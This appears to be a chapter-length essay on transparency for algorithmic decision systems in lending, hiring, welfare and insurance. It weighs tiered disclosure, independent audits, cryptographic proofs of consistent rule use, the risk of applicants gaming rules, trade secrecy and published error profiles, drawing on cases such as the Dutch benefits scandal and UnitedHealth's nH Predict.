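After the deadline for complaints, independent reviewers would reassess a random sample of all refusals, including uncontested ones, without knowing which letter each person had received. The lender would correct any mistakes they found, so the experiment would leave nobody worse off. Researchers could then compare how many of the wrong refusals each letter had helped to reverse. If a letter doubled the number of complaints, but mostly from people the lender had refused correctly, it would have raised hopes and costs without serving its purpose. A letter that people liked might be worse if it stopped them complaining, because wrong refusals could then go uncontested.

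The researchers should also record where each attempt failed. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) distinguishes five kinds of failure. In the first, the person doesn't know the reason for the decision. In others, she may have an explanation that she can't check, or win her challenge and see nothing change. A better letter would not let her check the explanation, and an adviser might not be able to get a successful challenge acted on.

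A regulator could test auditors by giving them hiring software with a known bias, without telling them what it is, and seeing who finds it. To learn whether published audits reduce discrimination, a city could phase in the duty to publish them at different times for similar employers and collect hiring results from all of them, including those that say the law doesn't cover their software. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees. Whoever carries it out will first have to find out which employers use such tools.

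## Can a tiered regime hide too much?

Outsiders can't tell which employers are breaking New York's hiring law, because employers decide for themselves whether it covers them. A tiered regime goes further by deliberately keeping some information from outsiders. Critics fear that companies and governments will use it to give a few people a convenient account and keep everything else secret.

### Explanation in place of disclosure

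An organisation can release original material, such as minutes, data or a model, or it can withhold it and provide an explanation instead. Busuioc, Curtin and Almada (2022), in *Reclaiming transparency*, argue that the debate about AI has replaced the first kind of openness with the second. An explanation is easier to read, but the organisation chooses what goes into it, and nobody outside checks whether it is true. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Transparency's AI Problem* describes a similar shift in government, away from disclosing source code and data.

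The European Central Bank did something similar, without algorithms, when it was under pressure to be more open. It resisted releasing raw information and argued that transparency also meant structuring information so the public could understand it. Busuioc and colleagues think the bank was trying to control what outsiders could examine.

They also describe the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority relied on software that disproportionately flagged people with a migration background. Some wrongly accused families went bankrupt, and thousands of children ended up in foster care. When parents challenged the decisions, officials said they could not see the data the software had used. A well-written letter from the tax authority would not have helped the parents much, because the officials writing it didn't know the reasons either.

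Few of these parents could have made much use of the model itself. Busuioc and colleagues reply that journalists, academics and campaigners could have examined it for them and raised the alarm. They object only to explanations that no outsider can check against the system. A tiered regime could meet this objection if someone independent did the checking.

### Is a court or an authority enough?

A company in the EU that wants to keep trade secrets from someone like CK must now give them to a court or supervisory authority, so the company no longer makes the final decision about what she may see. Before that judgment, Busuioc and colleagues had considered a similar arrangement in the draft AI Act, which gave authorities access to training data and, where necessary, source code.

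They doubted that authorities would know where to look. Companies monitor their own systems after selling them and report serious incidents, and an authority with few technical staff will probably spend its time on those incidents. The draft also gave people harmed by a system no way to complain to the authority. Legislators added a complaint process to the final Act, but someone who doesn't know that software misjudged her is unlikely to use it.

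Authorities also have to keep much of what they learn confidential. An official who finds a serious fault in a scoring model may be unable to tell the journalists or members of parliament who could act on it. The draft was even stricter about software for policing and migration. Only staff with security clearance could see the documentation, and the authority had to consult the public body using the software before disclosing anything.

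Reviewers may also become too close to the companies they review, which political scientists call capture. Cofone and Strandburg note that every intermediary has its own interests. They think an expert agency makes the most sense for reviewing private companies, and that legislators should consider who funds auditors. They also think groups representing the public should perhaps owe it a legal duty of loyalty. Reviewers may also need to understand both data science and the field in question, such as lending or child welfare, and few people do.

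These are good reasons not to rely on a confidential tier alone, but publishing everything would not solve the shortage of expertise. A better answer is to require the reviewers to report publicly on their work, as the Digital Services Act already does for audits of the largest online platforms. A data protection authority could similarly report, without revealing any formula, how many scoring models it had examined, how many explanations it had found to be false and what it had ordered companies to change. The public would also learn if the authority had examined no models at all.

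Public bodies could avoid some of the secrecy when they buy software. The Netherlands Court of Auditors found that ministries knew little about the algorithms they had outsourced, and that a minister asked about their quality would refer the question to the supplier. Busuioc and colleagues want public bodies to make suppliers give up trade secrecy as a condition of sale, or to develop models themselves. It is easier to demand this openness of a tax office, which can write the contract, than of a private lender that built its own model.

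### What could the public use?

In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk, a political theorist at Oxford, writes about decisions by governments. She objects to counterfactuals for individuals and to technical disclosure for experts because she thinks both leave citizens dependent on people they can't control.

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses software to score the risk that a child will be mistreated, and staff consider the score when deciding whether to investigate a family. Pamuk imagines a system of this kind giving parents counterfactuals, such as telling a mother that she could keep her child if she stopped drinking or moved house. She would have a way to keep her child, but would have to follow the advice without knowing whether it made sense. The county would gain power over how she lives. If a caseworker made the same demands, she could argue with them.

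A different problem with technical disclosure is that it can leave the people affected out of the debate. Allegheny County published much of its data and methods, commissioned two outside evaluations and an ethics study, and let a researcher watch its staff at work. The experts still disagreed. The software's designers reported that it had reduced racial bias, while other researchers found that its scores were racially skewed and that staff had limited the damage by distrusting them. In Pamuk's view, county officials never properly defended their choices in a public forum accessible to the affected families, so most of the argument took place among academics.

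Ananny and Crawford, whom Edwards and Veale cited, had made a more general version of this objection in *Seeing without knowing* (2018), which lists ten limits of transparency. They argue that people can see inside a system without knowing how it works, and can know how it works without being able to govern it. Busuioc and colleagues reply that transparency was never supposed to do all this, and that if nobody acts on the information, the fault lies with weak accountability rather than disclosure. The Allegheny County case partly supports both sides. The county's openness did not settle whether the software was fair, but it gave researchers much more information with which to debate the question.

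Pamuk wants officials to give what she calls a system-level justification. They would explain why the system has a particular goal, how well its designers trained it for that goal, and who gains and loses from the results. They would defend these choices by appealing to values such as fairness, in terms people without technical training can understand.

Her best example comes from Britain, where the government cancelled school-leaving exams during the Covid-19 pandemic and used an algorithm to assign grades. The algorithm relied on each school's past results and teachers' rankings of their students. Almost 40 percent of students got lower grades than they had expected, and good students at large state schools fared worst. A counterfactual would have shown each of them how to get a better grade, but not that the burden fell mainly on schools like theirs. The government explained that it had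 wanted to prevent grade inflation and keep results in line with earlier years. People disagreed with those aims without needing to read any code. After protests, the head of the exams regulator and the education department's most senior civil servant resigned.

This was an unusually favourable case for public debate because the algorithm did not use machine learning and a whole year group received its grades at the same time. A lender, by contrast, turns people down one by one, and its customers can't vote it out.

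A public tier could still contain most of what Pamuk asks for. Alice's lender could publish what it wants its models to predict, why it refuses anyone with one bad prediction out of five, and how often it refuses people from each district. Its managers would also have to defend these choices at a hearing or in answer to a regulator's published questions, because publication alone doesn't let anyone challenge their reasons. Citizens would still depend on experts to check the figures, but they could decide for themselves whether they approve of the policy.

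### Would it help to publish the source code?

*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) argues that disclosing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a decision was fair. Most people can't read code, and experts often can't predict from the code alone what a program will do. With machine learning, the code may reveal only how the model learned, because the decision rule comes from the data.

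People can read a published rule and still doubt that it was followed. A traveller pulled aside at an airport may wonder whether the rule or an official selected her. Kroll and colleagues therefore want organisations to prove that they announced a set of rules in advance and applied it consistently in every case, which they call procedural regularity. They propose cryptographic methods that can prove this without revealing the rules.

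One method is a cryptographic commitment. Before making any decisions, a lender applies a mathematical function to its model and publishes the resulting short code. Nobody can work out the model from the code, but the lender can't later substitute a different model without being caught, because the new model would not match the code. The lender then attaches a zero-knowledge proof to each refusal, showing that the committed model produced this result from this applicant's data, without showing how. Alice could verify that the lender had used the same model for her as for everyone else, and the lender's competitors would learn nothing from the proof.

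But Kroll and colleagues accept that a consistently applied rule can still be bad. Alice's lender could prove that it applied its house rule to every applicant and deleted everyone's newspaper visits above the same cutoff, without making its decisions any better. Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, replies to Kroll and colleagues that bias often comes from wider social processes rather than the code, so technical tools alone can't prevent it. A lender's program can work as intended and still pass on the bias in arrest records, so someone has to examine the results.

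The limits of source code are therefore a good reason not to make publication the main remedy, but they do little to justify withholding the code from an auditor. Busuioc and colleagues point to COMPAS, the software for predicting reoffending that ProPublica investigated. Journalists and computer scientists have tried to reconstruct it from outside, but without the actual model they still can't be sure whether it is biased.

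Kroll's *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* (2018) adds that a company deploying a system must have decided it was fit for some purpose. The company can disclose the choices and tests behind that decision, as Strandburg also observed, and if it ran no tests, secrecy hides its negligence.

### When can applicants cheat?

Organisations often say they must keep their rules secret because people would otherwise game them. School officials in New York City have used this argument, along with trade secrecy, to withhold details of the lottery that assigns children to schools. Some secrecy of this kind is reasonable. Kroll and colleagues accept it for tax audits, and Pasquale accepts it for search rankings.

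Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, argue that people can game an algorithm in only a narrow range of situations, even after substantial disclosure. Their 2026 article sets out four conditions, all of which must hold before a disclosure seriously increases the risk:

- The system measures something that only loosely matches what the decision-maker wants to know.
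- The disclosure concerns facts that people can change.
- Changing them costs people less than they would gain.
- The change improves their result without making them any more deserving of it.

Suppose a charity wants to hire people devoted to community service. If it looks for five years of volunteering at ten hours a week, it can safely disclose that test, because hardly anyone would do that much unpaid work just to get the job. If it discloses that it looks for a single ten-hour stint, people will volunteer for a weekend just to qualify. But that test was already bad before the charity disclosed it, because people volunteer briefly for many reasons.

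A borrower who learns that lenders reward paying bills on time may start doing so. Lenders want that result, so the last condition fails. Busuioc and colleagues contrast this with detecting benefit fraud from a household's water consumption. Poor measures like that one are much easier to manipulate.

Accurate rules are occasionally easy to game. If the police identify members of a gang by watching its hideout, the method may work perfectly until the gang finds out and moves. Cofone and Strandburg treat this as a rare exception, in which people can break the connection between a sign and what it indicates whenever they like. A decision-maker who claims the exception should have to explain why it applies.

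Disclosure may even help the organisation that fears it. *Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users* (2020) presents a mathematical model of a firm whose users change their behaviour to get better results. Under a broad set of conditions, the firm gains by making its algorithm transparent. The model describes an idealised firm, so it can't establish whether a particular lender should disclose its algorithm, but it undermines the assumption that any gaming makes secrecy worthwhile.

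### What do trade secrets protect?

The usual argument for trade secrecy is that companies would invest less in better models if competitors could copy them. Cofone and Strandburg find this plausible for an accurate commercial model that was expensive to develop. The argument makes less sense for a model that a government department built itself or had a contractor build to order, because the public has already paid for the work. It makes almost no sense for an inaccurate model, because there is no reason to encourage companies to develop more of them.

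Competitors can often learn a manufacturer's secret by buying the product and taking it apart, which usually limits how long the secret lasts. But nobody can buy a lender's scoring model, and each of its thousands of applicants sees only their own decision. The lender may also be the only company with the data, which it often collected cheaply in the course of other business. The lender could therefore keep its secret much longer than it needs to recover its investment.

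There is also little reason to expect secrecy to produce better models if outsiders can't tell good ones from bad. A company could then profit as much from a model that wrongly refuses people as from an accurate one. Publishing error rates would help correct this without letting competitors copy the model.

### Who gains from exaggerating the danger?

Cofone and Strandburg treat companies and public bodies that make important decisions as agents of the public, with interests that differ from the public's in predictable ways. A lender loses money on loans it should not have made, but its wrongful refusals mostly hurt the people refused. It can save money by neglecting those errors, and secrecy keeps anyone from noticing. It therefore has a reason to exaggerate the risks of disclosure, even when those risks are partly real. If it already approves many people who should have failed its test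 and has done little about it, its sudden worry that disclosure would help applicants cheat is hard to believe.

In *The Black Box is Usually a Choice*, Cofone describes the harm such secrecy can do. The American insurer UnitedHealth used software called nH Predict to estimate how long elderly patients would need care after leaving hospital. Journalists found that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 1 percent of its predictions. A Senate investigation found that the rate at which the company refused to pay for such care more than doubled after it started using the software. According to a lawsuit, patients won about nine in ten appeals, but fewer than one in 500 appealed.

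The patients who appealed probably had stronger cases than the rest, so their success rate does not show that most of the other refusals were wrong. But a rate that high should have prompted an investigation, and the company could have published the rate without revealing anything about how the software worked. In March 2026 a federal court ordered the company to hand over its policies, training materials and other internal documents. It did not order the company to publish its source code. By then years had passed, and patients had gone without care.

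Cofone and Strandburg want companies to first publish an error profile, which shows how often a system makes each kind of mistake about each group. Suppose a lender assesses 1,000 applicants from each of two districts and makes 100 wrong decisions in each. In the first district it wrongly accepts 80 people and wrongly refuses 20, and in the second it wrongly accepts 20 and wrongly refuses 80. The overall error rate is 10 percent in both, but four times as many people in the second district are refused a loan they would have repaid. The lender would then have to justify the difference or disclose more.

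These figures would only be estimates, because a lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Cofone and Strandburg accept this and would require companies to use the best available methods. An auditor with access to the data could check whether they did.

### When is it fair to withhold something?

A company that wants to withhold information from an audience should have to say exactly what the information is and what harm that audience could do with it. Alice's lender could meet this requirement for its cutoff of 40 newspaper visits, which applicants could easily exploit. It could not meet it for its house rule, which gives applicants nothing to fake, or for its practice of filling gaps with neighbours' data, since few people would move house to improve a score.

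People who don't get full disclosure must still get what they need for their own purposes. The lender can tell Alice that it deleted some of her visits without stating the cutoff. The public needs the error rates and the results of appeals, and neither the risk of gaming nor trade secrecy is a good reason to withhold them.

An independent authority must also see whatever Alice can't. It needs enough staff to examine the material and the power to order changes, and it must report publicly on its work. If the authority never opens the file, the lender is keeping its secret from everyone. A judge or regulator should set a date for reviewing the secrecy, because the lender may eventually recover the cost of developing its model.

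The hardest cases involve fairly accurate systems that people could game and that would be very expensive to improve. Cofone and Strandburg accept that keeping part of such a system secret may sometimes be best for society. Full disclosure could widen inequalities, because wealthier applicants can often afford better advice on how to exploit the system. In these cases, the company could publish the parts that people can't manipulate and show the rest only to an overseer. It should also have to show the overseer that it has looked for a rule it could safely publish.
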